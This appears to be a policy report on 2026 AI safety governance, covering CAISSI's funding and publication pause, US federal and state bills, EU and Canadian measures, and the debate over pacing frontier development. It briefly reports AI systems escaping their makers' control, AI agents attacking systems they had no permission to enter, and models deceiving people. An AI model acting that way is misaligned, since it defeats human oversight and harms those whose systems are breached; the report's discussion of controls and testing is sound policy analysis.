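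President Trump made "super intelligence" the official term in an order of 29 September 2026. The next month, the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The center has a new name but receives $10 million a year, the same as in 2024 and about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Britain's extra £120 million would fund the center for 16 years.

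The center has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was still filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear political officials will soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money.

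Signs of this change had already appeared in October, when The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

The largest loss for researchers is that the center has stopped publishing its findings. In June, officials told it to pause public reports on AI models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. At the time, there was concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The center still wasn't publishing in November.

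Secrecy is reasonable for some results, since a detailed account of how a model finds software flaws could help an attacker. But testing methods need outside scrutiny, because other researchers can't correct errors in a test they never see. Methods for testing AI agents are still poor. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that testers used to look only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way.

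### Whether the innovation label protected the work

In June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the center publish again. He argued that open findings help later researchers and strengthen the companies and groups that test AI. He also wrote that the center's reports on security flaws in models from China's DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). Budd made this spillover argument for publicly funded safety research almost entirely in terms of innovation and competition with China.

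The label may have helped the center survive. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, and an office with "safety" in its name would have been an easy target. The center kept its budget and its relationships with the leading developers, and in June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish it in law.

But the label did little to protect the center in the dispute over its reports. Officials were worried about national security, and an office that justifies itself by helping innovators is not especially well placed to answer that concern. Budd's letter didn't get the reports published either. Britain's institute has fared much better with "security" in its name, though the name probably isn't the main reason, since both Conservative and Labour governments have supported it. The center lacked a law that fixed its duties, its budget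 and its right to publish.

### Canada funds research, and Europe delays its rules

Canada has committed C$150 million and Germany €100 million to LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer kinds of AI. Canada's contribution is three times the five-year budget of its own AI safety institute. Yet Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) explains that the federal budget of November 2026 contained no replacement for the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a general AI bill that died in parliament.

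Canada supports safety research without a general AI law, but it has also proposed narrower rules. A bill from June 2026 would make chatbot and social media companies assess and reduce the risks of harmful content, and the budget set aside C$176.3 million over five years for a commission to oversee these duties and new privacy rules. The binding duties would cover everyday harms, while work on more advanced systems would get grants. Those grants are small compared with the C$1.6 billion that the government plans to invest, at most, in Cohere, a Canadian AI company.

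The European Union has a general AI law, the AI Act, but has delayed part of it. Changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 move the Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover.

The Commission presented the changes as a way to simplify rules and make Europe more competitive, which sounds like a concession to the brake framing. But there was also a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply weren't ready. A company that doesn't know what a rule requires may spend a lot of money on the wrong thing. The delay reduces that uncertainty for developers, but it leaves job applicants and others without the law's protection for longer.

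The Commission left the main duties for general-purpose models in place. Its AI Office can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. Europe has thus been firmer with frontier developers than with the makers of hiring software.

### Two California bills

State Senator Scott Wiener put both goals in the title of his 2024 bill, SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and pay for an outside audit every year. The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

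Despite its title, the bill divided AI researchers. Wiener called it "light-touch", and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it. Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng opposed it, and some critics argued that it would strengthen the largest companies. OpenAI, one of those companies, also opposed it.

Both houses of California's legislature passed the AI safety bill SB 1047 by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill judged models by their size and not by whether people used them in risky settings, and said this could create a false sense of security. He also warned that it might curtail useful innovation.

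Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It requires safety plans and incident reports and protects employees who raise concerns, but it has no audit or shutdown requirement. It revives CalCompute only if a later budget funds it. Its formal title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, does not mention innovation. Reducing the bill's duties evidently helped Wiener more than promising innovation in the earlier bill's title had.

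### Washington's plans before 2026

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced his SAFE Innovation Framework in June 2023. SAFE stood for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values) and explainability, and Schumer called innovation the "North Star". The framework placed no requirements on developers. After meetings with experts, Schumer and three other senators recommended in May 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence. Congress never passed a law enacting the whole programme.

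The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, was much more hostile to regulation. It proposed that federal agencies consider withholding AI funding from states with burdensome AI rules. Yet its section on accelerating innovation called for a research programme on interpretability, controlling AI systems and making them harder to attack, which the military research agency DARPA would lead with help from the center and the National Science Foundation. The plan also called for the center to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

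These items resemble much of the Singapore list. The administration treated safety research as a complement to innovation and most safety regulation as a brake, as Vance's remarks also imply. But the plan set no budget for the research, and its promise of more testing looks weaker now that the center has a $10 million budget and has published no reports.

### The order of June 2026 and the September accord

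Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by crediting America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The rest is mostly about security. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to design secret tests of AI models' hacking abilities. A developer whose model crosses a threshold can choose to give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

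The order rules out using this scheme to create a licensing requirement, so a company can refuse any delay, although refusing might be awkward if it hopes to sell to the government. The order's support for research is narrow. Officials must check whether existing grant programmes have money for applicants developing AI that finds software flaws, but the order provides no new money and has no programme on alignment.

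In September, after several AI systems had escaped their makers' control, leaders of eight technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release. At each company, an internal team and an independent outside auditor would separately check those controls, and a board committee would oversee the work. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), a favourable account, pointed out that the accord set no standards for any of this. The administration has also not explained how it will monitor the companies.

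The accord could still increase demand for safety research, because auditors need methods for measuring alignment.

### Obernolte's bills and the center's budget

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has put forward several overlapping proposals. The first was a 269-page draft bill he wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft would give the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, require large developers to plan for risks before releasing a model, and stop states from regulating AI development for three years.

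The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the text of that draft, lists the center's purposes, among them to "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI, to maintain American leadership in interpretability research, and to reduce national security risks. The center would test American and foreign models, develop voluntary standards, and publish tools to help companies find weaknesses in their systems. The draft would therefore fund safety research partly for its expected benefits to industry.

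Obernolte sponsored a separate bill that would make the center permanent as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for it. He called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

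The committee that approved this bill also voted 29–0 to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics and students access to computing power and data. Obernolte said that they needed it to develop safe and trustworthy AI, and that without it only large companies might be able to do advanced research. The resource would help with the problem that Upadhyay and colleagues want to solve with small copies of frontier models.

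In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the rules for developers into a new bill, the FRONTIER Act. The section-by-section summary lists no money for the center. In a press release from Trahan's office, Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin said that "innovation and guardrails are not opposites". Obernolte was more defensive in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, saying he wanted regulation to keep pace "without undermining American innovation".

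### Making tests compulsory

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed stricter rules on 10 November 2026 in the American AI Security Act. The table compares their bill with the June order and with the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

| | June 2026 order | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model or its safeguards | NSA and other agencies | Private organisations with a government licence | NSA |
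| Is it compulsory? | No | Yes, for the largest developers | Yes, for covered models |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | Continuous | 30 days before release, with a possible 30 more |
| Can the government stop a release? | No | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, until the developer follows NSA recommendations |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | In House committees, under revision | In House committees |

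Gottheimer's bill comes closest to the drug regulation that Ball opposes. But it limits the delay by letting a developer release its model if the government misses its deadline, according to MeriTalk. That protects companies from a slow agency, but an understaffed one could let dangerous models through by running out of time. Gottheimer says private testers can help but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. His bill mainly covers the review of finished models, so it would affect research only indirectly.

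The FRONTIER Act relies on the private inspectors that Ball prefers. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending face continuous inspection.

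The FRONTIER Act counts spending as well as revenue, so it would cover some powerful laboratories that have few customers. A company that spent $3 billion on AI and had $60 million in revenue would have to publish a safety plan under the act, whereas SB 53's heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue. But a company with the same spending and only $40 million in revenue would not have to undergo the audit.

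The bill also builds innovation into its definition of safety. Inspectors must judge whether a company's precautions are enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $10 billion, so the model would pass, even if the company had refused to buy a $100 million safeguard that would have cut the expected damage by $5 billion. The negligence formula that judges use would require the safeguard. Officials could close this gap, since the bill lets them set minimum requirements for safety plans.

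If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer objected. The usefulness of this power, like that of compulsory testing, would depend on the quality of the tests.

### One national rulebook

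The other main dispute in Congress is about preemption, which would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. Supporters usually rely on the brake framing. The technology trade group CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. If state laws do not slow adoption, more than nine-tenths of the estimated saving would disappear.

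Congress has so far been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. In December Trump issued an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court.

The White House has also opposed individual state bills, including one by Utah Republican Doug Fiefia that would have placed duties much like SB 53's on large frontier developers. In February 2026, White House officials told the state senate's leader that they were "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved it unanimously, but it died in the state senate. In June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the three-year freeze in Obernolte and Trahan's draft.

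The FRONTIER Act has no time limit on preemption but covers less. It would bar states from imposing new duties on frontier developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. The main targets are SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois.

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would set a federal minimum, overriding weaker state laws but letting states go further. Trahan's version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

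A federal minimum would leave companies with some of the cost they hoped to avoid, because a developer that sells one model nationwide may still have to build it to the strictest state's rules. At a debate on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument holds for laws on chatbots or hiring software, which affect many firms, but it is weaker against SB 53 and similar laws because few small businesses train frontier models.

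### What the new Congress inherits

None of these federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that Congress doesn't pass before its new members take office in January. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump will keep his veto, so a bill will probably need support from both parties.

In November, House Democrats and Republicans formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members, who plan to write bills and investigate the causes of AI failures. Senator Mark Warner, who may lead the intelligence committee, has proposed a testing process under NIST in his SAFE AI Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

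Other proposals aim to slow frontier AI development rather than reconcile safety with faster progress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency could protect the public.

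## The case for slowing capabilities so that safety research can catch up

People who want to slow frontier AI largely accept that safety research is a brake on innovation, but they think the technology needs one. They argue that capabilities are growing faster than researchers can learn to control them, and that slower growth would let safety research catch up. The mildest version of this idea is pacing, which means slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping all development.

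### The argument for buying time

The argument grew out of an older idea, differential development. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that people can rarely stop a profitable technology from arriving, but can influence when it arrives and what arrives before it. He therefore recommended speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones. For example, the world would be safer if fast vaccine production came before cheap tools for designing viruses.

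For AI, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Capabilities are advancing faster than safety research.
2. Some safety work takes calendar time however much money it gets, and much of it requires access to current models.
3. The danger depends on how capable AI is, not on the date.
4. If capabilities grew more slowly, researchers could therefore finish more safety work before AI became dangerous, and less of that work would be out of date by the time anyone used it.

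The first premise is plausible but hard to verify. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Nobody has a comparable measure for safety research, which may also have sped up.

Suppose AI has to pass through three stages before it becomes dangerous. The safety research finished by then is

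m₁t₁ + m₂t₂ + m₃t₃,

where t is the number of months each stage lasts and m is the number of projects researchers finish per month during it. As AI tools improve, m rises. With invented values of 1, 2 and 4 projects a month, and four months for each stage, researchers finish 28 projects. If capabilities grow half as fast, each stage lasts eight months and they finish 56.

As Christiano argued, extra time is worth more when AI is close to being dangerous. Six extra months would add six projects in the first stage and 24 in the last. Dario Amodei uses similar reasoning to explain why he now supports a slowdown but saw little sense in the pause proposed in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and act on their own, so researchers can learn much more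 from them.

Nobody knows when the last stage begins, so a government that waited for the ideal moment could miss it, especially if it had no means of slowing capabilities.

### The staff letter

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" potentially dangerous AI work, as Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The following month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

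The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter asked only for the ability to slow AI development, though *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported the letter as a call to do so. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the narrower request let people sign even if they thought a slowdown would be premature. Dean Ball, who opposes a licensing agency for AI and had joined OpenAI, signed it. He didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

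The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but only a small minority of staff signed. In an early count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, based on LinkedIn figures for each company's size.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September, after AI agents at several companies had attacked computer systems they had no permission to enter. He called for a slowdown now and proposed three steps:

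1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law made agreement difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

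Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators immediately and compared them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. The evaluators come first because a promise to slow down is worth little if rivals can't check it, as Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests.

He wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training. But he thought pacing could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if it delayed critical levels of capability by even a year or two and researchers spent that time on alignment.

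### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a possible law based on five principles. The first three are risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The fourth would limit how quickly AI can help build better AI. The fifth, pacing the frontier, would block developers from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

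Amodei's proposed speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It is meant to stop a feedback loop in which each model speeds up the development of the next. In an extreme example, a company takes 120 days to build a model with the help of its latest one, and each new model halves the time for the next. The build times of 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, and so on, add up to 240 days, so in theory the company could produce an endless series of models in eight months.

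Real companies couldn't do this, because training runs and new chips take time. But the example shows that if every model has to wait w days before it helps develop the next, a company can complete at most about 365/w rounds of improvement a year, however good its models become.

| Waiting period | New models in the first year | Most possible in any year |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | no limit |
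| 14 days | 8 | 26 |
| 60 days | 2 | 6 |
| 90 days | 2 | 4 |

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei said it might lengthen. This keeps a new model from starting work on its successor the day it is ready, but in the example it allows four times as many new models in the first year as a 60-day wait.

The rule exempts safety work, so Anthropic's safety researchers can use a new model while capability researchers wait. This is differential development on a small scale. Its effect depends on how the company classifies its projects, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, could count as either safety or capability research.

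Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, it loses about as much progress in a six-week delay now as it would have lost in a 12-week delay then.

### Whether companies need permission

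David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, responded to the September essay with "go ahead". In a post that Townhall (2026) quotes, he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow it by slowing their own work. He thought they needed neither the government's permission nor an antitrust exemption, which he said would let them form a cartel.

When Anthropic loosened its safety policy, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that halting training while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). Amodei's estimate of the gap between companies supports him. If rivals are only a few months behind, Anthropic and OpenAI would soon lose their lead by pausing alone.

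Kaplan's answer goes too far. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that one company's credible commitment to caution can lead its rivals to slow down too. Anthropic has since unilaterally delayed a training run, and OpenAI followed Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies usually become more interested in the practice. Sacks is therefore right that companies can do more without a law, but they probably won't accept a delay so long that they would lose their position.

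Sacks also suggested that the two companies "agree not to build" superintelligence. This conflicts with his wish to leave antitrust law alone, because competition authorities are suspicious of agreements between dominant companies to hold back a product. A narrow exemption for published safety agreements approved by a regulator would reduce the legal risk without permitting a general cartel.

### Liability and motives

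Sacks argued that companies already have good reasons to be careful, because customers avoid unpredictable models and a developer whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous claims. He therefore thought slowing down was "simply good business". Investors didn't seem alarmed by the training delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, although a single day's trading can have many causes.

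But liability is a weak incentive when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, as Trout argues. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In his November essay, quoted by Mowshowitz, he writes that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. This answers Sacks's complaint that the companies wanted an approval process to replace product liability.

From 9 December, EU rules will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless. *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) presents strict liability as the choice Sacks recommends, but Europe adopted it alongside the AI Act rather than in place of it.

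Another objection is that the plan is regulatory capture, in which leading companies shape the rules to keep out rivals. People who favour regulation can share this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern may well be genuine, but doesn't want him to have so much power over the decision.

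Trump questioned the companies' sincerity for nearly the opposite reason. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* in The Straits Times, he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He and Sacks can't both be right about the same rules, because rules that would bankrupt the leading companies can't also be a good way to protect them from competition.

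The details of a law are better evidence of capture than its supporters' motives. A waiting period most restricts the company with the best new model and gives its rivals time to catch up. Capability thresholds are more suspicious because they could stop a rival from overtaking the leader. Sacks also questioned METR's independence, saying it had close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Amodei's plan would allow government agencies to do the compulsory testing or license the organisations that do it, which would help make testing independent if officials chose the inspectors.

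### Washington, Beijing and the size of the lead

Trump objected mainly that a slowdown would help China. He told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins", and argued that winning would help the United States deal with the risks, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium for the same reason but wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

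Amodei agrees that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he wants to preserve the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models against theft, and preventing rivals from copying models' abilities by training on their outputs. In effect, these measures would slow China so that the United States could slow down too without losing its lead.

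He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if all the leading American companies waited and Chinese ones didn't. The year or two he hopes to gain would use up all of it. A slowdown that long would therefore require Chinese cooperation, export controls strong enough to slow China by a similar amount, or Chinese developers to be unable to advance without American models to follow.

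The export controls also make cooperation harder. China's Foreign Ministry responded to the September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. That reading is understandable from Beijing's position, because under the plan China would accept limits on AI while remaining cut off from the best chips.

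Neither government has ruled out talks. China's leaders have warned about AI's dangers too, and President Xi Jinping has called for a global governance framework. After Xi visited the White House in September, the two countries set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could give them some practice in sharing information, which a later agreement to slow down would require, but it is far from such an agreement itself.

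### Who would control the brake

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, takes AI's risks seriously. But in her 2025 essay *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI*, she argued that many safety proposals rely on central control, which could concentrate power and suppress the experimentation through which societies usually adapt to new technology.

One objection to slowing capabilities is that someone would need the power to inspect AI companies and stop training runs, which might be dangerous. In his response to Amodei, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. A president who could also halt a model's development might spare friendly companies and punish companies that criticize the president.

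Supporters of pacing can reply that rapid progress may concentrate power even more, in whichever company or government gets far enough ahead. They can also design limits that leave officials little discretion, such as a fixed 60-day wait for every frontier developer, which is harder to abuse than a power to decide case by case. Amodei would let states pass stricter rules in most areas, so the federal government wouldn't have complete control.

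An international agreement is harder to reconcile with Toner's concern. Inspectors would have to look for secret training runs at data centres around the world, and someone would have to punish violations. A longer or stricter slowdown would require more power to inspect and punish.

### Research that needs stronger models

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation would fund safety research without slowing AI progress, partly because more capable AI gives researchers better tools. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, made a related argument in *The Checklist*. He wrote that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology, and he made staying close to the frontier perhaps its top early priority, subject to strict safety conditions.

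Castro is right that better tools speed up research, but pacing doesn't take existing tools away. In the three-stage example, researchers finish 28 projects in the first 12 months if AI develops at full speed, and 16 if it develops at half speed. But at full speed AI has become dangerous by then, while at half speed researchers have another 12 months and finish 40 more projects.

His argument is stronger when the danger continues even if some companies slow down. Criminals can already misuse existing models, and a foreign rival might keep advancing. In those cases the date matters as well as the level of capability, which contradicts the third premise of the argument for pacing. A hospital defending itself against hackers wants the best defensive tools as soon as possible.

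Money can also substitute for time in some kinds of research. A 12% share of a company's research computing for one year gives safety as much computing as a 6% share for two years, if the total stays the same. Before the summer's incidents, Mowshowitz thought companies were "massively underinvesting" in safety. He expected that shifting resources towards it would increase sales and be good for the companies, even if capabilities grew slightly more slowly. But extra funding can't shorten an experiment that has to follow an agent's behaviour for six months, and it does little to speed up a legislature.

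The effect on research also depends on when the delay happens. If a company trains a model and then waits before using or releasing it, safety researchers can study it in the meantime. If the company delays training, researchers have only today's models to study, and these may be too simple to show how later ones will fail, as Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were. But delaying training is safer if the model could escape or cause damage during tests.

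### Whether companies would use the time well

Amodei wants companies to spend the extra time on alignment, interpretability, testing, and what he calls "operational excellence", which roughly means running AI development more carefully. Anthropic's training delay is an early test of this approach. The company moved more staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times.

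This work is useful, and some of it might prevent an accident like those of the summer. But the total doesn't show how serious the issues were, and fixing known kinds of security flaws is different from discovering how to align a much more capable model. Anthropic could also have done some of the work without a delay by hiring more people or moving staff from other projects.

Delaying training may gain less time than it seems to, because companies can keep acquiring chips in the meantime. Josh You found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year. If its computing power for training grew at the same rate, the company would have about 17% more after six weeks and four times as much after a year. It could then train a larger model and recover part of the lost progress. Limits based on capability would prevent this better than a delayed start date, provided evaluators could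 measure the capability reliably.

Altman told Fortune that he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, WYSO reports. The delay could relieve some pressure to release products quickly, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular research.

Companies could use a pause in capabilities work for things other than safety research, such as improving their existing products. The best way to prevent this would be to require them to meet specific safety goals before they resumed, and to let outsiders check the results.

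### Those who find pacing too weak

Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's programme but doubts it would constrain anyone enough. In his commentary on the November essay, he argues that a company could meet a requirement for risk reports without making its models safer. The leading developers already test their models and use outside testers, so a law requiring testing would change little unless a bad result had consequences. He also writes that companies haven't given the embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

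Mowshowitz disagrees more deeply with Amodei about whether careful management can make AI safe enough. Amodei believes it can and says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how the company would recognise that it was wrong. He thinks even the safest current practices are "woefully inadequate", so encouraging other companies to copy them doesn't justify racing to stay ahead.

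Amodei opposes a complete pause. He thinks it is infeasible, would deprive people of AI's benefits, and could let authoritarian states get ahead. Mowshowitz wants to know whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it. If he would, his objection is mostly practical, and better ways to verify an agreement could remove it. If he would still object, the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is and how much people would lose by waiting.

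Some members of Congress want to go further than pacing. Representative Ro Khanna called in September for a full pause on self-improving AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. The same month, Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would therefore criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the new Congress.

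A ban on AI self-improvement would avoid some of pacing's weaknesses. Companies couldn't satisfy it with a report, and it wouldn't depend on whether safety researchers could finish their work in an extra year. But lawmakers would still have to define self-improvement. AI already helps write the code that companies use to develop new models, so they would have to decide how much of that help to allow. A broad definition could stop ordinary programming, while a narrow one might let a company continue by keeping a few people nominally in charge.

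A ban that also covered precursor systems could prevent safety researchers from studying the models they most need to understand. They would have much more time, but might eventually run out of useful experiments on weaker models. Lawmakers could exempt research done under strict security, but that would leave some dangerous systems in existence and require inspectors to check that nobody used them for anything but research.

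Slowing development also requires a rule for when it can speed up again. Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January, and Amodei has said the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Until a law sets a standard, each company will decide for itself whether safety research has caught up.

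## Who uses each framing, and whether it persuades

Companies, campaigners and governments also use the two framings to win votes and money, and the same speaker often switches between them depending on the audience. The framing that best fits the evidence may not be the most politically effective.

### Speakers and their interests

Industry groups that oppose new rules usually argue that safety policy slows innovation. The best-funded group is Leading the Future, a network of political committees that launched in August 2025 and has received more than $140 million. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. These donors would gain if lighter rules made AI companies more valuable.

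By 26 October 2026 the network had spent about $35 million on that year's elections. Nearly a quarter of this went on opposing Alex Bores, a Democrat who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. But the network's support is a poor guide to a candidate's views on safety, because it also spent $259,000 supporting Jay Obernolte and endorsed Josh Gottheimer, both of whom have proposed compulsory outside checks on frontier developers.

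Supporters of regulation also have funding. Two former members of Congress founded a rival network, Public First, and Anthropic gave $20 million to the affiliated group Public First Action. Anthropic's critics suspect that this donation, too, was self-interested.

AI companies use both framings. They tell customers that safety makes their products better, and in September they told lawmakers that the technology needed restraint. *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reports the warnings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft alongside critics' fears that regulation would stifle innovation.

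Governments and think tanks tend to prefer the complement framing. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* asks how the British government can build "justified trust" to speed up adoption. A promise of economic growth helps a ministry that has to compete with hospitals and schools for funding.

Some safety organisations work with industry on shared research, while others openly want a slowdown. After the midterms, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued that the United States must at least slow the AI race while models are near human level.

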